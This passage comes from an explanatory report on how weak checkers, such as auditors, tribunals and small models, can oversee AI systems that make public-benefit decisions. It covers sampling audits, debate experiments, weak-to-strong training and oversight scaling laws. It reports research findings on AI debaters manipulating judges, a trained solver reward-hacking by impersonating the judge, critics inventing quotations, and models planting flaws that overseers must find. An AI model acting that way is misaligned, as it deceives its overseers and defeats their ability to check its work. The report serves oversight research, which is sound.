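Somebody also has to judge whether the decisions were any good, and nobody can read a million files. The arithmetic of sampling is the same as for spot checks on a prover. If a fraction $p$ of the decisions is wrong, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one error needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

cases, rounded up. That is 299 if 1% of decisions are wrong and 2,995 if 0.1% are. At ten minutes each, 299 cases take about 50 hours rather than 167,000.

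As before, the total number of decisions hardly matters. It makes a slight difference only because an auditor who never draws the same case twice gradually uses up the correct ones:

| Decisions in total | Sample needed if 1% are wrong | Sample needed if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 2,990 |
| 100,000,000 | 299 | 2,995 |

So an AI-run institution can't escape this kind of audit by making more decisions. This is one of the more encouraging findings for weak checkers, since the volume of AI decisions is a large part of the worry.

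A sample with no errors supports only a modest conclusion. If 299 cases contain no error, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong. At an agency that makes a million decisions a year, that still allows for almost 10,000 wrongful ones. If the agency wrongs 50 people, a sample of 299 has a 1.5% chance of including any of them. The auditor would need to sample about 58,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

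Errors that mostly affect one group are also easy to miss. Suppose 2,000 of the claimants are carers and the agency wrongly refuses 200 of them. A general sample of 299 has only a 6% chance of including one of these refusals, while a sample of 29 carers would probably include one. But somebody first has to suspect that carers are badly treated, and the records have to show who is a carer. Complaints are useful because people who have lost money know which case to look at, but people who have received too much rarely complain.

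Like a prover, the agency has to commit to its log before the sample is drawn, which it can do by publishing the log's root. The cases must then be chosen with a source of randomness the agency doesn't control. Election officials in Colorado, for example, roll ten-sided dice in public.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers miss one in five, the required sample rises from 299 cases to 373, which is manageable. If they would never spot a kind of error, such as a well-forged payslip, no sample is large enough for them to find it.

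One advantage of sampling over logs and proofs is that a reviewer with only a few hundred cases has time to look beyond the file. The US food-aid programme SNAP has worked this way for decades. States review roughly 50,000 of its more than 20 million households each year, and the reviewers interview people and confirm their incomes instead of relying on the file. Based on these reviews, over- and underpayments together made up an estimated 10.93% of benefits in the 2024 fiscal year.

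However, the states review their own decisions, and federal staff recheck only some of the cases. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased their reviews to make their error rates look lower. Outsiders can learn little from a random sample if the institution decides what counts as an error.

### Hand-checking an election

US election officials use nearly the same arithmetic to confirm machine counts. A risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark developed in the late 2000s, keeps the chance of accepting a wrong winner at or below a chosen limit $\alpha$. In the version that needs the fewest ballots, officials draw paper ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of that ballot.

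Let $\mu$ be the winner's reported lead in votes divided by the number of ballots. A misread ballot changes the lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine gives the loser's vote to the winner. So if the reported winner really lost, the machine must have misread at least a fraction $\mu/2$ of the ballots. Putting $p = \mu/2$ into the sampling formula gives roughly $-2\ln\alpha/\mu$. Officials commonly use

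$$n = \frac{-2\gamma\ln\alpha}{\mu},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant slightly above 1, usually about 1.04, that leaves room for an occasional mismatch. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and a lead of 10%, they need 63 matching ballots, whether ten thousand people voted or ten million. If they find too many mismatches, they draw more ballots, and in the end they count everything by hand.

Kalamazoo, Michigan, tried a variant after the November 2018 election for governor. Officials examined 40 of about 27,700 ballots. This sample was enough because the winner led by more than half of all the ballots, even though most ballots had no individual machine record to compare with.

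Georgia had a much harder case in November 2020, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about a quarter of one percent of five million votes. By the formula, a sample of about 2,500 ballots would have been enough if the state could have matched each ballot to its record. It couldn't, and without matching, the sample would have needed around a million ballots, so officials counted all five million by hand. They confirmed the winner and found nearly 6,000 ballots that four counties had left out of the original count. Nobody could have discovered those by checking only the ballots that the machines had recorded.

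A separate record of each of the agency's decisions can reduce the work of an audit several hundredfold. But elections are easier to audit, because a few misread ballots don't change who won, while each wrongful refusal harms somebody. Almost anyone can also read a ballot, whereas deciding whether a woman had good cause to leave her job takes some knowledge of the law.

### Keeping the files private

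Benefit files also differ from ballots in that they identify people. For the parts of a decision that are ordinary calculation, the agency can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that every logged payment matches the formula without revealing anyone's income. Chiesa and colleagues mention a system, OATH, that certifies the fairness of decisions while protecting the data of the people affected.

This fails when the decision depends on somebody's judgement, as Chiesa and colleagues' impossibility result of October 2026 showed. Their proof uses a table with a row for every possible secret file and a column for every question that an official might answer about it. The agency claims to hold a file whose row contains only favourable answers, but doesn't want to reveal which row it is. If no such row exists, a dishonest agency can pick a row at random, pretend that all of its answers are favourable,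 and otherwise behave like an honest one. The verifier can catch the lie only by asking the official about that row, so it has to know which row the agency picked. Since the honest and dishonest agencies send the same messages, a verifier that can catch the dishonest one must also learn the honest one's secret.

Adding a second AI to argue against the agency's AI doesn't help. If both can see the file, either might leak it. If only the agency's AI can see it, the second AI and the judge together are in the same position as the lone verifier.

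The practical damage is probably smaller than this sounds. In the proof, the official's answers are random, but a real official can often judge a letter with the names and addresses blacked out. Signed judgements restore confidentiality for anyone willing to trust the signer. Sampling also limits exposure, since a reviewer with a duty of secrecy reads only 299 files.

### What the law requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act classifies AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and help both the provider (the system's developer) and the deployer (here, the agency) monitor the system. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose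 logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. Deployers have the same duty under Article 26, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

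None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that installs its AI in 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could therefore make more than two million decisions before the logging rules apply to it.

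Delayed technical standards were one reason for the postponement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and are still developing the others.

Even a complete set of Article 12 logs may not be enough to reconstruct a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many serious failures, which arise because roles were unclear or because the human overseer didn't oversee anything. IAPP makes a similar point about deployers who offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they had authority to decide, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

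Article 12 also doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident. An agency could keep it in an ordinary database that its own staff can edit, and a claimant whose appeal takes eight months could find the relevant entries gone. Publishing a 32-byte Merkle root of the log each day would make later changes detectable, but somebody would still have to keep the entries for as long as people can appeal.

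## Do debates between strong models help weak judges reach the right verdict?

A published log can prove that the woman's letter reached the agency, but someone still has to decide whether caring for a parent was good cause to leave a job. The agency's AI may defend its refusal with an argument that few people could have written, and the judge may be a citizen, a tribunal member or a small public model. In theory, debate helps such a judge because an equally strong opponent points out the faulty step in the argument. Researchers have tested this with people and small AI models as judges, and the results depend a good deal on why the judge is weak.

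### Judges who could not see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported an influential early success. Each question was about a science-fiction story of around 5,000 words and had two possible answers. Two copies of a strong model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three short rounds. The judge, either a person or an AI model, saw the arguments but not the story. A simple program marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

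Without help, people chose the right answer 60% of the time and AI judges 48%. After a debate, people chose it 88% of the time and AI judges 76%. Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, helped less, with people reaching 78% and AI judges 54%. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and no opponent was there to point out the errors.

The difference grew when the researchers generated several drafts of each speech and kept the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancies. An explanation of an agency's decisions by its own AI is a consultancy, so this result is a bad sign for any regulator that relies on such explanations.

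Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the methods on nine sets of questions, with AI judges of different strengths. Debate again beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the sides, but its results were more mixed when compared with a judge answering alone. Where the judge could not see an article that the debaters had read, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything that the debaters saw, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant gain, and Gemma 7B did worse than it had without the debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse with debate than without it when the debaters were copies of itself.

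Judges did best when they could read the article themselves. If a court can open and understand a file, it should read it before listening to two AIs argue about the contents.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose its own side, as an agency's AI normally would. In consultancy, judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued against it, judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

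### A gap in information or a gap in skill

The judges in the story experiment lacked information. They could have answered most of the questions if they had read the story, so a debater could help just by quoting the right sentence. A judge who lacks skill has all the evidence but still can't work out what follows from it. More quotations don't help this judge much, so the debater has to reduce the dispute to something the judge can recognise as wrong.

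A benefits agency would create both kinds of gap. If it overlooked the woman's letter, her side can produce it for anyone to read. But suppose the agency argues from a statistical model that most people in her position could have kept working, and the model's designers used data only on carers who had kept their jobs. Most readers would miss that flaw even if every document were public.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers only a gap in access to information. They also stress that it depended heavily on verified quotations. Without them, the debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a story in which that answer was correct. Tamper-evident logs and signed bank records could serve the same purpose in a dispute over benefits.

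### Five pairs of models

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with a judge less skilled than the debaters. In the debate condition, a strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or to a puzzle about the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A second copy of the model, the critic, stated whether it agreed with the solution. Both then argued their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution alone. The judge saw the whole problem in both conditions, and the researchers did not assign the models answers to defend.

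The researchers scored judges by a measure called macro-F1, which stops a judge from doing well by approving everything. For correct solutions, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the correct solutions that the judge accepts, $FP$ the wrong solutions it accepts, and $FN$ the correct solutions it rejects. A matching score measures how well the judge picks out wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 65% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is right 65% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 39%.

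| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | How often the judge checked the claims, in consultancy and in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
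| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

So debate brought gains of 7 to 16 points in three pairs and none in the other two. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. An outsider would want this improvement because the agency's own AI can be expected to argue that its decisions are right.

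Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement scored as well as judges who read the full exchange, and the two formats produced the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A second consultant could not replace the critic on the programming problems, because it gave the judge more advocacy but no independent check of the solution.

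### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairs to two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the problem and the solution. The critic had no clear advantage of this kind in either pair where debate failed. Second, the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the failed pairs, judges checked much less after a critic's statement and tended to summarise its objection as though it were testimony.

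A good critic can make checking easy, for example by naming one input on which a program gives the wrong output. The judge then only has to follow the program on that input to confirm the error. But the critic's own accuracy still seems to limit the result. In every successful pair, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's.

Debate can fail even when the critic is better at checking solutions than at producing them. Every debater model was better at checking, including those in the two pairs where debate failed. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly classified 76% to 91% of the proposed solutions.

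With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis that fits their data. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions, as the simpler prompt for the Qwen pair showed.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested weak judges on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Answering alone, the judges were right 19.6% of the time. After a debate they were right 49.2% of the time, about what they would have scored by picking between the two models at random. They reached 57.0% after reading two separate cases with no exchange between them, which again suggests that debating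 adds little. The best result, 62.1%, came when the two models cooperated to settle their disagreement.

That last figure is weaker evidence for oversight than it looks. The models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The score therefore measures how often the two models persuaded each other of the right answer, with almost no contribution from the judge. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants are honest, but if both work for the agency, their consensus is just the agency's position.

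### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human decisions about little-known developments in science and technology, including some from the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

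Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Consultancy did not help, as accuracy was 51.3% before it and 48.8% after. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, which are too small to conclude much from the nine-point difference between the final scores. The change within the debate group is better evidence, since noticeably more people switched to the right answer than away from it.

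AI judges did not benefit in the same way. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of these facts already, so a debate added little and could still mislead them.

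By the same reasoning, the human gain may come mostly from getting missing information, since the topics were obscure but the arguments didn't require long chains of reasoning. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88%, and the difference is likely partly because they could rely on verified quotations, while participants reading about supersonic aircraft had only the debaters' unverified claims.

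### Debaters who manipulate the judge

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's habits. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue about four short detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to be manipulative, by padding the argument with detail, using professional jargon, relying on logical fallacies, or repeatedly returning to the facts the speaker had presented at the start. Including the four original debates, there were 68 dialogues. Each of 369 people judged one without having read the story.

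Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30% of the people who read a manipulated dialogue could identify the manipulating side. Those who could followed that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were no more likely to name the right culprit. Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

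The design probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in a real debate. The researchers kept a manipulated dialogue only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the jargon or the fallacies. This is a serious limitation because debate depends on the opponent's replies.

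Liu and colleagues also report that speaking order had a large effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was the same in every version of a given story, and accuracy ranged from 29% on the hardest story to 72% on the easiest. With only four stories, the difference could come from the stories themselves. A tribunal should still randomise the order, since doing so is easy.

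The main findings of the two human studies are compatible because they answer different questions. Carro and colleagues compare the same judges before and after an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues compare debates with and without manipulation, and didn't measure what people thought before reading one. Debate could make judges more accurate on average and still favor whichever side manipulates better by several points. Carro and colleagues say their results concern the average case, not the worst. An agency whose developers select its AI for winning disputes would be closer to the worst case.

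The studies disagree on whether confidence predicts accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern. In the detective stories, however, confidence did not predict accuracy. This may be because mystery writers plant misleading clues, and a reader who falls for one may feel very sure. If so, confidence would be least useful when one side has a reason to mislead, as an agency defending a bad decision does.

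### Counting votes

Several judges can do better than one. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, majority votes among people went from 43.1% right before the debate to 62.5% after it. Votes weighted by each person's confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy that any group of people reached. Both results come from regrouping existing answers, not from separate experiments. Both methods gained about 19 points, so the weighted vote was just under 3 points more accurate both before and after the debate. Confidence was a poor guide in the detective stories, so the plain majority looks like the safer rule.

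Voting has a well-known weakness. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

At $p=0.58$ this is 62%, a modest improvement. At $p=0.29$, the accuracy on the hardest detective story, it is only 20%. Extra judges make a majority more reliable if most people would see through the agency's argument, and less reliable if most would be fooled.

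People who discussed a debate after reading it were no more accurate afterward (62.2%) than before they talked (63.0%). When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because copies in the minority tended to give way. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven made up of different models with different personas. A court that wants an AI jury should therefore not fill it with copies of one model. If the jurors are people, the court may as well count their votes before they talk.

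### What happens when the debaters train against the judge

All of these experiments used finished models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to win the approval of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge stayed fixed. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward.

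When the solver trained alone, it soon learned to win without being right by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of cases. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

In the debate condition, the same model also trained as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the fraction of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the fraction that rejected it. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not collapse afterwards. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and having the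 true answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because developers without the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, often in bold type or capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving the solver a turn to answer the critic restored much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to what the normal judge had achieved without that turn.

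The extra turn didn't help the normal judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found about rebuttals. A judge needs to hear the reply to an objection only when they can't check the objection themselves and must rely on the other side to expose a bluff.

Even with the normal judge, the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, because without a limit the critic wrote at great length and won nearly every case. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. The researchers also told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but it lost reward whenever it confirmed one, and late in training it rarely did.

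In another of their experiments, the model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones quite well. When the researchers instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. A public critic could therefore find a real error and still fail to convince a judge of it. All of these experiments used mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong, and the researchers expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to detect in less exact fields.

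### Who supplies the critic?

The experiments support the theory's requirement of a strong opponent. The researchers provided one, usually another copy of the system under examination. The public can't use its own weak tool as both judge and critic, because a critic no better than the judge appears to add nothing.

The agency could offer to run the critic itself. The training study used the same model as solver and critic, and only their rewards made them opponents. But outsiders would have to trust the agency to reward the critic for finding errors, show it the whole file and use the full-strength model. The transcript would still look like a debate if the agency secretly chose a critic too weak to find the agency's errors.

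A legal-aid charity or an ombudsman could rent a rival company's model instead, and may not need long debates. If the judge can check the objections, one short critique of each disputed refusal should give most of the benefit of a debate. If the judge can't check them, the agency should get one reply to the critique. The critic also needs a reason not to attack sound decisions, such as a fee that drops each time an objection fails.

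Anyone planning to rely on this arrangement should first test it as Elasky and colleagues recommend, by measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. An ombudsman could set aside a few hundred old refusals that courts have already reviewed, withhold them from the agency, and count how many of the unlawful refusals the critic finds and the judge then rejects. This would work well for calculation errors or missing evidence. On questions of good cause, past rulings are the closest thing to correct answers, but courts don't always agree with one another.

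## How far behind the institution's AI can a checker be?

An ombudsman who tests a critic and a judge on old refusals learns how well they check the agency's present AI. But the agency will probably buy a better AI next year, and the ombudsman may not be able to afford an upgrade. The ombudsman then needs to know how the share of errors caught changes as the capability gap widens. If the share falls gradually, the ombudsman can compensate by checking more cases, but that won't help if it collapses at some point.

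### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

One well-known experiment seems to show that a very large gap is tolerable. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI far more capable than themselves. They had no such AI to study, so they let a small model stand in for the people and a large one for the superhuman system:

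1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained the large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for how well the student could do.

The student almost always outperformed the small model that had labelled its training data. This is weak-to-strong generalization, and they measured it by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

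$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

If the small teacher model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 74%, the student has recovered 14 of the 20 points, a score of 0.7. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0.

The student could have learned to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has often already learned the task from its earlier training on text, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task the trainers mean. In line with this, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones.

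The results varied a good deal by task:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-way language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Going through models of intermediate size |
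| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training without preference labels |

Developers use the task in the last row to teach a chatbot what people want. It is closer to an official's judgement than a chess puzzle is, and it had the worst results. When the gap was large, the student's accuracy on this task often rose for a while and then fell because the student had started to fit the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about five percentage points to the share of the gap recovered, but identifying that moment would have required the correct answers.

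On the language questions, the confidence method raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It trains the student to favour its own answer where it disagrees with the labels. That is harmless in an experiment whose designers have the correct answers, but a supervisor without them can't tell a model that is right to disagree with its teacher from one that is confidently wrong.

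*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks at when the method works, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the original language tasks. A student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right only 70% of the time, and the paper's proposed explanation is that the two know different things. Students gained more when their mistakes overlapped less with the teacher's, so the method helps little when both models are wrong about the same cases.

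Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why their set-up may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, which makes them more likely to copy human errors. The large models in the experiment had also already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

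### Why this doesn't help an outsider

Even a perfect result would show only that a developer can train a strong model on poor labels. An outsider checking the agency's finished system can't retrain it, and comparing its answers with a weak tool's can be misleading.

Suppose the small model and the student from the example answer the same yes-or-no questions. When they disagree, exactly one is right, and more often it is the student. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 45% of the questions, and the student is right in about two thirds of those cases. An ombudsman who treated each disagreement as an error by the agency would therefore be wrong about two thirds of the time.

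Weak-to-strong generalization could still help the public *build* a checker. A regulator could download a strong model, train it on decisions that officials have reviewed imperfectly, and hope that it ends up more accurate than the officials. But this checker would be a strong model, so it wouldn't support the claim that a weak one is enough. The regulator would also have to find out whether the training had worked, and the experiments used correct answers to do that.

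### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied finished models that oppose each other. In each of their games, one model tries to get something past another. They rated both sides with Elo scores, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating is $E_o$ and the rating of the system it oversees is $E_s$, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

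$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_s-E_o)/400}}.$$

If the overseer and the system it oversees have equal ratings, each has an even chance of winning. If the system is 400 points ahead, the odds against the overseer are 10 to 1, and at 800 points they are 100 to 1.

A 400-point lead in general ability may not translate into a 400-point lead at a particular job. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They modelled skill at each game as a line with a plateau at each end. Below some minimum general ability, a model can't play at all, and a slight improvement makes no difference. Above that minimum, skill rises steadily with general ability until the model plays as well as anyone can, after which further ability doesn't help.

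One test of the idea used a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who has just said 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next number in that series by adding five minus whatever the opponent adds. A ten-year-old who knows this trick and goes first will beat any AI. The models' results broadly followed the predicted shape, and the strongest models' results levelled off once they had found the trick.

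A weak checker is safest on the upper plateau. Comparing savings with a legal limit belongs there, as does checking a formal proof if the checker has enough memory and a sound kernel. The comparison gets no harder when the agency makes its AI far more capable.

The four oversight games were less tidy. Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ratings and used them to predict how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points ahead:

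| Game | Predicted success | How general ability affected the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% | Judges improved, and debaters stayed about level |
| Finding a hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% | Both improved, the overseers faster |
| Finding a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% | Both improved, the side planting the flaw faster |
| Containing an AI in a role-play | 9.4% | The overseer improved, and the AI stayed about level |

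Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but this is barely evidence of oversight because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. In the other games, a random overseer almost never wins.

The ratings behind the debate figure are more encouraging, because judges did no worse when the debaters were more capable, and better judges had more success. If that held for the agency, a tribunal good enough to judge today's debates could keep judging them as the debaters improved, provided the two debaters were well matched.

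### Checking in small steps

The predictions already allow for *nested* oversight. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next, until the chain reaches the system people want to oversee. This makes the gap at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed.

Whether splitting oversight into steps helps depends on how hard the overseer's side of the game is. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both models are equally capable, and each point of general ability adds a point in the game for both. Against a system 400 points stronger, direct oversight succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Using four steps lowers the total to 52%. Without the overseer's advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

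A chain of checkers can therefore build on an advantage the overseer already has, but it doesn't help an overseer who lacks one. It would also be awkward for the public to run, because a charity would have to test and defend every model in the chain, and the agency could attack whichever one was weakest.

These percentages are not reliable estimates for a real institution. The models were only prompted to play their roles and had not been trained to win. The planted flaws were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues assumed that the steps of a chain are independent, though a model that gets past one step might well corrupt the next. Votes on a chatbot website are a rough measure of ability, and surely a worse measure of skill at welfare law. The games also end with a winner, whereas an agency's error may never be discovered.

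### Stronger systems make less visible mistakes

Many of the agency's errors would be honest ones. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models catch such errors, using 15 models and about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model solved the problems and checked samples of all the models' solutions without seeing the correct answers. The paper rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

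The checkers rejected more correct solutions when the problems were harder. They tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution, and on hard problems their answer was often wrong. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the checker had made such an error in its own answer. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions the checkers caught.

Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all the checkers caught a smaller share of wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to the strong model failing only on harder problems. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make superficial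 errors, while strong ones make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason from it consistently, so the result looks sound.

A checker that catches a smaller share of a better system's errors can cancel out part of the benefit of that system. Suppose the agency's old AI wrongs 100,000 claimants a year and its new one only 40,000. If a checker catches 68% of the old system's errors and 17% of the new one's, it misses 32,000 of the old errors and 33,200 of the new ones. The new system is much better for claimants as a group, but slightly more of them suffer an error that nobody notices.

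In the programming game, by contrast, Engels and colleagues found that among planted flaws that worked, those by more capable models were no harder to detect. This is probably because their models planted rather simple flaws, so the result provides little evidence about subtle errors in a long case file.

A more capable checker helps in some cases. On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with the checker's own ability to solve them, but on hard problems it barely improved. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%. On hard problems in the other subjects, more capable checkers did no better than less capable ones, and in verbal reasoning they did worse than guessing.

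Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the small model Qwen2.5-7B as checkers. They kept only the solutions that a checker accepted and measured how much the share of correct ones rose. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest and the hardest problems, and on solutions written by strong models, but in those cases neither checker raised the share by more than about ten percentage points. Easy problems left few errors to remove. On the hardest problems and the strongest models' solutions, the small model could replace GPT-4o only because GPT-4o also helped little.

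The same data suggest narrowing the gap by giving the agency a weaker AI. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the larger of two Gemma 2 models scored 10.3 percentage points higher than the smaller. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the lead fell to 2.5 points. A legislature could require the agency to use a less capable AI whose mistakes are easier to see, and spend the savings on a good checker. The agency would then have to redo more rejected cases, so the people affected would wait longer.

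These models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's are far stronger, so the exact catch rates are surely out of date. But the trend also appeared in models that reason at length before they answer.

### A second opinion from another family

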